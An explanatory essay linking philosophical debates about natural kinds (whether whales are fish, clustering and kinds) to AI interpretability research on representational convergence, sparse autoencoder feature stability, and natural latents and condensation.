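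Even Boyd thought that human purposes help fix natural kinds. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) explain that he saw kinds as products of how people's classifying practices engage with the world, not as features of the world alone. His mechanisms are therefore not a complete alternative to purposes. A biologist chooses the question, and the mechanisms then limit which categories can be used to answer it.

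### Is "fish" a good category?

The criteria of purpose and common cause lead to different conclusions about fish. Taylor concludes that nobody should use the category, with or without whales in it. For the biological purposes he considers, such as tracing how a trait changed over generations, "fish" is either less useful than clades or no use at all. He infers that modern biology has not shown that whales are not fish, since it has no category of fish to exclude them from. Science has no category of beautiful paintings either, but it would be absurd to conclude that science has shown that *The Last Supper* isn't beautiful.

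Taylor thinks ordinary speakers stopped calling whales fish because they wrongly believed biologists had discovered that whales are not fish. He also considers whalers, who once insisted that whales were fish. A whaler needs to know how whales swim and avoid danger, but does not need a category that also includes herring.

His argument about biology is stronger than his argument about how other people use the word "fish". He admits that he hasn't examined every use, and he leaves out some obvious ones. Someone who runs an aquarium, for example, needs to keep oxygen in the water for animals with gills, which is a good reason to have a word that covers salmon and sharks but not dolphins. People also noticed the difference long before modern biology. Davis points out that Aristotle listed fishes and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) as separate kinds in the fourth century BCE. Speakers of Old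 High German similarly likened the bat to a mouse, with a word that meant roughly "flutter mouse", even though bats fly like birds.

Davis defends "fish" even though it is paraphyletic. The imaginary opponent calls this inconsistent, since anyone who appeals to descent ought to accept only clades. Davis answers that descent matters only because related animals tend to be alike, and this tendency has exceptions. Four-limbed vertebrates acquired so many adaptations to life on land that it makes sense to have a word for their relatives that didn't. "Monkey", "reptile" and "protist" are useful for similar reasons.

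To support this, Davis imagines an evolutionary tree from another planet that shows only names and dates. People who saw it would not invent a paraphyletic group, but they could not tell which clades were important without also knowing what the organisms were like.

Davis does require a good category to be a connected region of the tree. Fish meet this condition because a path connects any two fish through ancestors that were also fish. A category of fish plus dolphins fails it, because the path from a salmon to a dolphin passes through hoofed animals that walked on land, and these would also have to count as fish for the category to be connected.

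This puts Davis closer to Mayr than to the cladists, and the same objection applies, that somebody has to judge when a branch has changed enough to leave the group. Predictions can help with that judgement. If the group predicts its members' features much better without the branch than with it, that is a good reason to exclude the branch, though this may be a matter of degree.

### Agreement among investigators

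Franklin-Hall tries to define natural kinds by the purposes they serve without counting categories such as ceiling fans. She proposes that a natural kind is a category that would serve actual investigators and most of a wide range of possible investigators whose scientific aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from theirs. She calls such categories bottlenecks because many different lines of inquiry converge on them.

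People with different interests can arrive at the same category for two reasons. First, features come in clusters, so people who care about different features may still group things the same way. A student of dolphins' breathing and a student of their blood would both have reason to separate dolphins from sharks. Second, some things help to explain many different phenomena. Neurons, for example, help to explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so scientists who study quite different animals all need the category.

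Franklin-Hall's own counterexamples show where agreement stops. Some features of the immune system vary so much within a species that an animal may match members of other species better than members of its own. Tooth wear can depend on local food, so different species in one place may have more similar wear than members of one species in different places. An investigator who cared only about these features would not want to classify animals into the usual species. Franklin-Hall can reply that such an investigator is unusual, but she must then say how much an investigator may differ from actual scientists and still count. She accepts that people set this limit themselves.

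Ereshefsky and Reydon object that nobody can check what imaginary investigators would choose. This is fair, although real investigators provide a partial check. Aristotle and modern zoologists both separated dolphins from sharks, despite having very different theories. But human investigators have similar senses and often similar training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they differed more.

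### Can a clustering algorithm identify natural kinds?

Clustering algorithms, which group data without labelled examples, might seem more impartial than a human investigator. In 2023 the philosopher David Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds by means of clustering algorithms, "or something very much like them". Mollema (2024) explains in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* that Watson thought it made no difference whether a computer or a brain carried out the procedure. Watson did not equate natural kinds with whatever an ideal algorithm would find, because a computer may be unable to find some of them. He also allowed that the same data can have several good groupings, each suited to a different question. Pet photographs, for example, might divide into cats and dogs or into breeds.

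Tom Sterkenburg objected that the clustering algorithm itself contributes little to finding natural kinds. Someone must first choose the data and a measure of distance, and those choices determine whether the algorithm finds natural kinds. Someone must then test whether the clusters support predictions or fit into scientific laws. Sterkenburg added that clustering has no clear standard of success, citing Kleinberg's theorem that no clustering rule can meet all three conditions Kleinberg proposed.

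Watson (2023) made the claim more modest in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*. By Mollema's account, Watson agreed that not every clustering algorithm identifies natural kinds but maintained that some can identify some of them. He argued that choices about data and distance are part of the algorithm, since any learning method would look empty without the choices that set it up. He also proposed that successful clusters should be stable when the analyst repeats the procedure on different samples of the data, and should generalise to new data. He wrote that he had meant all along that such algorithms are "an essential component of any effort to identify natural kinds".

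Watson is right that an algorithm needs a measure of distance to cluster anything, but counting the measure as part of the algorithm does not make it a good one. Stability and generalisation don't show that the measure is good either. The program that sorted fur seal skulls partly by sex would probably do the same with a new sample, and a zoologist would still have to work out that males and females were not separate species.

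Mollema criticized both sides of the debate. He thought Sterkenburg had asked too much, because an algorithm without a mathematical guarantee can still help scientists approximate natural kinds, and whether it does so is an empirical question. He also argued, against Watson, that everyday human categories are not good enough to count as natural kinds. People apply the word "water" to many liquids that contain much besides H₂O. He therefore wanted to drop "natural" and say only that people identify kinds by something like clustering. This claim is easier to defend, but it leaves out the part of Watson's claim that bears on whether a category is arbitrary.

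A short blog comment, *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, suggests instead that algorithms construct clusters and someone else has to identify those clusters with kinds. It quotes Watson's own example of how to do this, which is to compare patient survival across clusters. Suppose researchers cluster tumours by gene activity and find that patients in one cluster live much longer than those in another. Survival times weren't used to form the clusters, so the difference is evidence that the clusters reflect something important about the disease. A surgeon may still prefer to classify tumours by the organ they grow in.

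## Matching AI representations by similarity

Franklin-Hall looked for categories that many different investigators would want. AI researchers similarly check whether two separately trained neural networks represent the same things as similar. If they do, those similarities are probably more than an accident of one training run.

### Comparing two networks

Researchers usually can't compare two networks unit by unit, because one may have 768 activations for each photograph and the other 4,096, and the tenth unit in one may be unrelated to the tenth in the other. Instead, they feed both networks the same inputs and record the activations at a chosen layer (a stage in the network's computation). For each network, they calculate how similar its activations are for each pair of inputs, then compare the two resulting tables of similarities.

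Taxonomists made the same kind of comparison when they set a classification of storks by skeleton beside one by courtship. The two networks correspond to the two sets of characters, and the inputs to the storks. (This parallel with phenetics and the ones that follow are inferences from the two literatures, not claims by the AI researchers.)

One widely used score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. After subtracting the average activation pattern, let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of inputs *i* and *j* in the first network, which is the sum of the products of their activations, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for the second. Then

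$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the two tables are identical apart from an overall scale.

Another score uses only nearest neighbours. For each input, the researcher lists the *k* closest other inputs in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. If the lists for input *i* are $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, the score for *n* inputs is

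$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

The two scores can disagree. Suppose one network has a single unit, with activations of 0 for a dolphin, 1 for a shark and 100 for a horse, and a second network has activations of 0, 49 and 100. Each animal has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap is 1, the highest possible score, when *k* is 1. CKA is only 0.77, because the shark is very close to the dolphin in the first network and nearly halfway to the horse in the second.

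### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from pictures, text or other data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then scored each pair of models by how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two shared, using the pair of layers that matched best. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely.

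Huh and colleagues expected pictures and text to yield similar representations because both depend on the same world, much as Sokal and Sneath expected larvae and adults to yield roughly the same groups because both depend on the same genes. If the hypothesis is right, a capable AI system may well have concepts close to human ones. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so some of the agreement could come from the people rather than the world.

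### Agreement by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of units in a layer. With many units and few inputs, unrelated activations line up to some extent by accident. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA when the inputs to the two networks are paired at random:

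$$\text{chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of directions in which each network's activations vary. With 1,001 inputs, CKA is 0.2 by chance if each network has 200 equally important directions, and 0.5 if each has 500.

Chance has much less effect on shared neighbours. Each of an input's *k* neighbours in one network has a *k* in *n* − 1 chance of being on the other network's list, so the expected overlap is

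$$\text{chance overlap} = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

This is 1 percent for ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs, however wide the networks are.

The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers should correspond, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Even if the scores are due only to chance, the best of 2,304 will usually be higher than the best of 144.

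Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the inputs to one network, so that a photograph of a lighthouse may now go with a caption about a beetle, and recompute the score. Each network's own similarities stay as they were, but the correspondence between the networks is gone. If the original score was the best over all pairs of layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the best score again. After a few hundred shuffles they find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the scores exceed, and rescale the original score *s*:

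$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using the same 1,024 images and captions. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to very close pairs of inputs showed no agreement after the correction, so the models' representations seemed to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart they are.

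Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They call it a refinement of the Platonic one. Networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the example of the dolphin, shark and horse shows that they can share neighbours and still differ on distances.

### Neighbours in a larger collection

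The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1 percent, but they may not be very close. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that two models can pick the same neighbour merely because the collection contains nothing closer. If it contains only two cars, both models may match one to the other. If it contains thousands, the vision model may match a photograph of a car to one in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make.

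They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched larger and larger collections for their neighbours. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. They also found that the benefit of a stronger language model levelled off among recent models, and that allowing several valid captions for one image lowered the agreement.

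An overlap of 0.008 is still far above the level expected by chance, which is less than 0.000001 for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an above-chance overlap shows only partial similarity. In a taxonomist's terms, the models agree fairly well about the broad groups near the top of a phenogram, but much less about the small groups at the bottom.

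Some pairs of networks agree on fine detail, so the measure does not make this result inevitable. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384, each doubling cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, but the overlap between two vision models by only about 14 percent. The overlap between two copies of one language model that started from different random values hardly changed.

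Similar designs may also make networks' representations more alike. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the next moment in simulated scenes, such as a robot pushing an object. Each network used a different fixed image encoder. The networks with transformer encoders mostly became more alike during training, while the one with an older encoder design, ResNet, stayed different. The ResNet version was also worse at most of the tasks, so this result doesn't clearly refute the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns capable models.

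### Links and lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. Clustering organisms by their closest members uses the same kind of tree, because each merger adds one of the tree's links.

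Across 204 pairs of models, shared links rose with model capacity just as shared neighbours did, even after the permutation correction. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the two networks, and steadily increased this penalty.

| Penalty for different lengths | Shared neighbours: score left | Shared tree links: score left |
| --- | --- | --- |
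| None | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Ten times stricter | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| A hundred times stricter | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter penalty must lower the scores, so the fall alone proves little. The advantage of larger models also faded, for both neighbours and links, which is stronger evidence. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are related, at every scale, but much less on the distances between them.

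The spanning tree may reflect global structure less than it seems to. Shi and colleagues proved that it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, as long as no two distances are equal. In the models they tested, these links made up about 88 percent of the links that two trees shared. The number of other shared links usually exceeded chance but was not shown to increase with model size. This seriously weakens the evidence for global agreement, because most of the spanning-tree score repeats the nearest-neighbour score.

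Shi and colleagues also doubted that Gröger and colleagues had ruled out global agreement as measured by CKA. Suppose the best-matching layers of two networks score 0.5, where chance would give 0.1, but another pair would score 0.4 by chance because its layers have so many directions. The permutation test on the best score sets its threshold near 0.4, which leaves a corrected score of only 0.17. Testing only the best-matching layers would leave 0.44. If larger models have more layers with that many directions, the correction can hide a real increase in agreement.

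This seems to happen in practice. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models went from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction. But when Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they studied. The LLaMA-1 figures come from only three model sizes, so they are better evidence of how much the correction can change a result than of how these models behave. Whether representations converge globally remains an open question.

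How researchers prepare the activations can matter as much as which score they choose. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. With clipping, both scores increased with model size at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family (correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for shared neighbours). Without clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. Pheneticists had the same problem when they standardized their data.

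### Naming the equivalence group

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies an equivalence group, the set of coordinate changes that count as changing only the description. They compare three groups, each containing the next.

| Group | Changes it allows | What survives them |
| --- | --- | --- |
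| Affine | Any reversible stretching or mixing of axes, and shifts | Straight lines, the dimension of subspaces and how they intersect |
| Similarity | Rotations, reflections, shifts and one change of scale for all axes | Also angles and ratios of distances, and so nearest neighbours |
| Isometry | Rotations, reflections and shifts | Also the distances themselves |

CKA and shared-neighbour measures don't change under similarity transformations, but they can change under other affine transformations. Whether two networks match can therefore depend on which group of transformations is allowed. If all affine transformations are allowed and a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, almost any two networks count as equivalent, much as affine transformations could give Michener and Sokal's bees nearly any phenogram. If only isometries are allowed, models with different widths and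 training goals will hardly ever match. Yao and colleagues conclude that the Platonic hypothesis has no definite truth value until someone specifies the group.

A larger group makes a claim stronger, because the claim has to survive more changes. Researchers can't always choose a small one, since the design of a network may allow changes that leave its behaviour untouched. Language models usually contain a mechanism called attention, which computes a "query" and a "key", both lists of numbers, for each piece of text. The product of one piece's query and another's key determines how much the first draws on the second. If a matrix $\Lambda$ transforms the queries and its inverse transpose transforms the keys, every product stays the same:

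$$(\Lambda q)^{T}(\Lambda^{-T}k) = q^{T}k$$

Suppose a query is (1, 1) and two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The products are 2 and 0, and the keys are at right angles. Now divide the first number in every query by ten and multiply the first number in every key by ten. The query becomes (0.1, 1) and the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1). The products are still 2 and 0, so the network computes exactly what it did before, but the keys now point in almost the same direction. The angle between them was a fact about how somebody wrote the network down, not about what it does. (A common way of encoding word order, which rotates queries and keys, permits fewer of these changes but does not eliminate them.)

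This matters in practice for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys that point in similar directions. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but it could discard different pieces of text in two versions of a network that compute the same function. The change that turns one version into the other has no effect on the residual stream, the main channel that carries activations between layers, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

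The choice of coordinates also affects whether two common ways of locating a concept agree. A linear probe is a set of weights that predicts from the activations whether, for example, a text is about diamonds. Another method subtracts the average activations for other texts from the average for texts about diamonds. Suppose both methods give the direction (1, 1). Stretching the first axis tenfold changes the difference to (10, 1), but the probe then needs weights of (0.1, 1) to make the same predictions. The two directions are then about 79 degrees apart.

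One objection is that training produces a particular network, and the angles are real properties of that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that any more general conclusion requires showing that the angles are stable across training runs. Shi and colleagues tested this on a simple linear network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. With ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on CKA or on neighbours at any finite sample size, because each run kept axes set by its random starting values. With a penalty on large weights, runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. Larger image networks only partly followed the theory, since they agreed on neighbours even without the penalty when given enough images.

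### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Whole representations can match without revealing which part of either one stands for diamonds. To find candidates, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation pattern *h* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, e_i$$

Each direction $e_i$ is a candidate concept, or "feature", and $z_i$ measures how strongly it is present. The full set of directions is called a dictionary. Training adjusts the directions to reconstruct *h* accurately while keeping nearly all the $z_i$ at zero. Because the method measures reconstruction error as ordinary distance, stretching the axes can change which features it finds.

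Even with the same axes and data, the features an autoencoder learns depend on the random seed that sets its starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30 percent of the features appeared under different seeds. A blog post by EleutherAI, their research group, reports about 53 percent in another comparison, and less overlap between autoencoders with more features. People could still recognise a meaning in many of the features that did not recur.

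These percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose's method and pairs features whose directions have a cosine above 0.7, meaning the angle between them is less than about 46 degrees. Its strictest measure also requires the part that detects a feature and the part that reconstructs it to give the same match.

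The largest study of the problem is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the small language model GPT-2. To count a feature as reappearing in another run, they required only that some feature in that run's dictionary pass the 0.7 threshold. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5 percent. More training reduced the unstable share to about 8 percent, where it levelled off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder can function well without reproducible features.

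The unstable features also mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them did little harm, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones responded more often to phrases and broader meanings.

Some of the instability comes from the choice of axes. Unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space but divided it along different directions. Similarly, one of the two taxonomists measured a lizard's head and trunk, while the other measured its head and total length. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared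 in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that shared regions can cause instability, but not that they explain every unstable feature in GPT-2.

Stability also depends on the training rule. In an older type of autoencoder, 81 percent of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 percent for the study's main type. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by pooling the features from many runs, keeping those that recurred most often and training briefly again. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and reconstructed the activations nearly as well.

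Stability was also a better check than plausible explanations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, an automatic test could still rate the features as highly interpretable, but few of them recurred across seeds. Checking stability can expose features that are artefacts of one run, but it can't show that a recurring feature is the concept a researcher was looking for. Researchers can get a different kind of evidence by changing a feature and observing how the network's behaviour changes.

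A further problem is that the features found depend on the size of the dictionary. The post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that larger autoencoders learn some features similar to those in smaller ones and some that are entirely new. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, concluded that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary and found that many of these were combinations of features from a smaller one. For example, a large dictionary might have one feature for "polar bear" where a small one combines "bear" and "Arctic".

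So neither size gives a complete list of basic units. Paulo and Belrose call the result a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size to suit the task if no better method is found. Sokal and Sneath's unit characters similarly depended on the study.

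## Latent variables that different agents can translate

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the random seed and the size of the dictionary, so it would help to know in advance which concepts any good model must contain. John Wentworth, who proposed that the members of a good cluster are independent given a summary of it, has worked on this question with David Lorell. Their main result is a theorem about latent variables, the unobserved quantities that a model posits to explain what it observes. (A doctor who sees a fever and a rash, for example, may posit an infection.)

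Quine popularised the problem that two theories can make the same predictions with quite different inner workings. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) therefore imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can in principle work out the value of Alice's.

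### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose all the beetles in a nest are the same colour, either red or black, while their lengths vary independently. A zoologist takes two beetles from one nest. Let $X_1$ be the colour and length of the first beetle, and $X_2$ those of the second. The first beetle's colour predicts the second's, and Alice's model explains this with a latent variable for the colour of the nest's beetles.

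A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the two parts of the data if they are independent given its value. In Davis's argument, for example, a dolphin's genome mediates between its blowhole and its flippers. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latent variables to mediate, so each variable must fully explain why the two beetles are alike.

But a complete record of the first beetle also mediates, because it leaves nothing about that beetle to predict. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a condition called redundancy, which says that each part of the data is enough by itself to recover the latent variable:

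$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

| Candidate variable | Mediates | Redundant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour of the nest | Yes | Yes |
| Colour and length of the first beetle | Yes | No |
| A constant, such as "these are beetles" | No | Yes |

### Why the translation exists

The main step is to show that if a variable $R$ is recoverable from each part, then any mediator $\Lambda$ determines it. Fix some value $\lambda$ of the mediator. The two parts are now independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent as well. But both of them equal $R$, so they always agree. For any possible value *r*, this gives

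$$P(R=r \mid \lambda) = P\big(f_1(X_1)=r,\ f_2(X_2)=r \mid \lambda\big) = P(R=r \mid \lambda)^2$$

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Given $\lambda$, one value of $R$ is therefore certain and all the others are impossible, so $\Lambda$ determines $R$. (This version of the proof assumes that $R$ has separate possible values, like red and black.)

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it can be recovered from each part. Bob's variable mediates between the parts, so it determines Alice's. If Bob's is also a natural latent, each determines the other, so they carry the same information.

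No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use the complete record of either the first beetle or the second as his latent variable. Alice's variable can be a function of each record alone only if it is redundant.

Bob's freedom also means that the guarantee can be weak. If his "latent variable" is a pile of photographs of the first beetle, the colour of the nest is a function of it, but nobody would say that Bob has a concept of nest colour. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any single variable in Bob's model represents the colour, or that the translation is easy to compute, and someone looking for "diamond" in a neural network would want both.

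Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect some systems to represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains its information. A system with limited capacity to carry information from one part of the world to another should therefore tend to represent it. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, so it should be useful to a system that cannot rely on any single input. The argument seems plausible for systems with these constraints, but it is a prediction about how they learn and does not follow from the theorem.

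### An approximate version, with a coin

Exact natural latents are rare. Suppose two weather stations agree about rain on 90 percent of days, and each sometimes reports rain when the other doesn't. Only a constant function of one station's report always equals a function of the other's, and a constant doesn't explain why the stations usually agree, so their reports have no exact natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow for errors, which they measure in bits. The entropy $H(R \mid X)$ is the average number of bits needed to state $R$ for someone who already knows $X$. Suppose the two parts still share $\epsilon_{med}$ bits of information given the mediator, and each part leaves at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits of $R$ uncertain. Then

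$$H(R \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

To see why, suppose someone knows $\Lambda$ and then observes $X_1$. At most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits of $R$ remain uncertain. From $X_1$, they learn no more about $R$ than they learn about $X_2$ and $R$ together, which is at most $\epsilon_{med}$ bits about $X_2$ plus $\epsilon_{red}$ bits for whatever $X_2$ leaves uncertain about $R$.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest dividing 1,000 rolls of a biased die into two batches of 500, and a coin works in the same way. Suppose the probability of heads, *p*, could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The flips are independent given *p*, so *p* mediates exactly. The share of heads in a batch typically differs from *p* by

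$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}}$$

which is never more than about 0.022. Two people who each saw one batch would therefore give similar estimates of the bias.

But neither of them could give *p* to ten decimal places, so the exact bias isn't redundant. Its first decimal digit is closer to redundant. Stating one of ten possible digits takes 3.3 bits, and a batch of 500 leaves only about 0.4 of those bits uncertain, mostly for coins near a boundary such as 0.3. By the theorem, any mediator that Bob uses leaves at most about 0.9 bits of the digit uncertain.

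But the first digit is not a perfect mediator. Coins with biases of 0.31 and 0.39 have the same first digit, and a batch of flips can help tell them apart. The two batches share about 3.4 bits of information, of which about 0.6 remain after one knows the digit. Coarser rounding would make the variable easier to recover but worse at mediating, and finer rounding would do the opposite. With longer batches, a finer rounding could be both easy to recover and good at mediating.

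With two flips per batch, the flips are still independent given *p*, but redundancy fails. Two heads could easily come from a coin with a bias of 0.55 or 0.95, and on average a batch leaves more than 2.8 of the digit's 3.3 bits uncertain. The theorem's limit is then above 5.6 bits, which is useless because the digit has only 3.3.

How someone divides the data therefore matters even for one coin. The bias is nearly a natural latent if the thousand flips form two large batches, but not if each flip is a separate part, because one flip gives very little information about the bias.

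### Condensation

A nest has one colour, but most things share some features with many others and some with only a few. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with a whole system of latent variables. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory by contrasting it with compression. A compressed diary of the birds at a feeder takes little space, but a reader may have to unpack all of it to look up one starling. Condensation instead measures how much a reader must read to answer particular questions.

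Demski imagines an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerk's workload is the total length of those notebooks.

Suppose the questions are about three beetles from one nest. The nest is equally likely to be red or black, and each beetle is equally likely to be large or small. A full description takes four bits, one for the nest's colour and one for each beetle's size. The table gives the number of bits the clerk must fetch.

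| Arrangement | One beetle | Two beetles | Three beetles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A separate notebook for each beetle | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook for colour, one for each size | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest bits possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first arrangement is enough for compression because it stores everything in four bits, but the third is better for condensation because the shared fact has its own notebook. A reader can then answer a typical question from a small part of the information, an advantage that Demski (2026) calls local relevance in *Condensation and relevance*.

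In Eisenstat's mathematics, the answers are "given" variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and the notebooks are latent variables. The latent variable $L_A$ has the set of tags *A*, and the latents tagged with a given variable must be enough to reconstruct it. If a visitor asks the set of questions *Q*, the cost is

$$\chi(Q) = \sum_{A \cap Q \neq \varnothing} H\big(L_A \mid L_B \text{ for all } B \supsetneq A\big)$$

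The sum covers every notebook with at least one relevant tag. Each notebook counts only for what it adds to the more general ones, because the clerk fetches those anyway. Similarly, a book on fluid mechanics can be shorter if its readers also have one on differential equations. The sum cannot be lower than the entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches that limit for every set of questions.

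Eisenstat's objectivity theorem applies to two perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set of tags, the latent with those tags and all the more general latents above it in one condensation together determine the corresponding group of latents in the other. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, an approximate version of the theorem limits how much information the translation can lose, though the translation may also have to use some neighbouring latents.

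But individual notebooks need not match. One clerk's notebook for the first beetle might record whether it is large, while another's might record whether it is both large and red or neither. Anyone who also has the colour notebook can work out the size from either, and both arrangements are perfect. The objectivity theorem therefore doesn't exclude the kind of artificial character that Watanabe's theorem made hard to dismiss. It guarantees only that the size and colour notebooks together match the "both or neither" and colour notebooks together.

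In 2026 Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang showed that anyone who has a natural latent can build a simple condensation from it by giving it every tag and keeping a separate notebook for each part of the data. They also showed that a good condensation contains many variables that are weakly redundant, meaning that one can still recover the variable when any one part is left out. Such a variable is fully redundant over a group of parts if nearly everything those parts share with one another is common to all of them. Condensation also includes facts about a single part, such as one beetle's size, which can't be natural latents because no other part reveals them.

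Some data have no good condensation. Suppose two independent flips of a fair coin determine a third variable, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Any two of the three variables are independent, so no two share information that a single notebook could hold. Three separate notebooks hold three bits in total, but the variables together contain only two bits of information. Demski also thinks the theory is a poor model of thinking, because it ignores how much computation an answer takes. The rule that the clerk fetches every tagged notebook seems artificial to him, and he finds it hard to justify except by the theorems it makes possible.

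### Concepts that take many observations to recover

In a perfect condensation, every latent can be recovered from any single given variable it contributes to. Real concepts seldom meet this standard. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a weaker one, "almost perfect" condensation, in which a latent need only be recoverable from enough of the variables it contributes to. A coin's bias can meet the weaker standard even if each flip is a separate variable.

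According to his outline, if the latents in both condensations contribute to sufficiently different sets of variables, they should pair off one to one. Without that separation, a small group of latents in one condensation should still determine each latent in the other. Objects in a picture may lack this separation. A tree and one of its branches are different things, but they overlap, so someone who saw everything except the area around a large branch might misjudge the tree's shape.

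In 2026, Jan Kirchner tried to apply the original score to language models. He took candidate concepts from sparse autoencoders and from principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most. He converted each candidate to a yes-or-no variable, tagged it with the word positions it correlated with, and computed how many bits the resulting notebooks saved. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86 percent of the possible saving. It also scored higher than principal component analysis on the opening words of children's stories.

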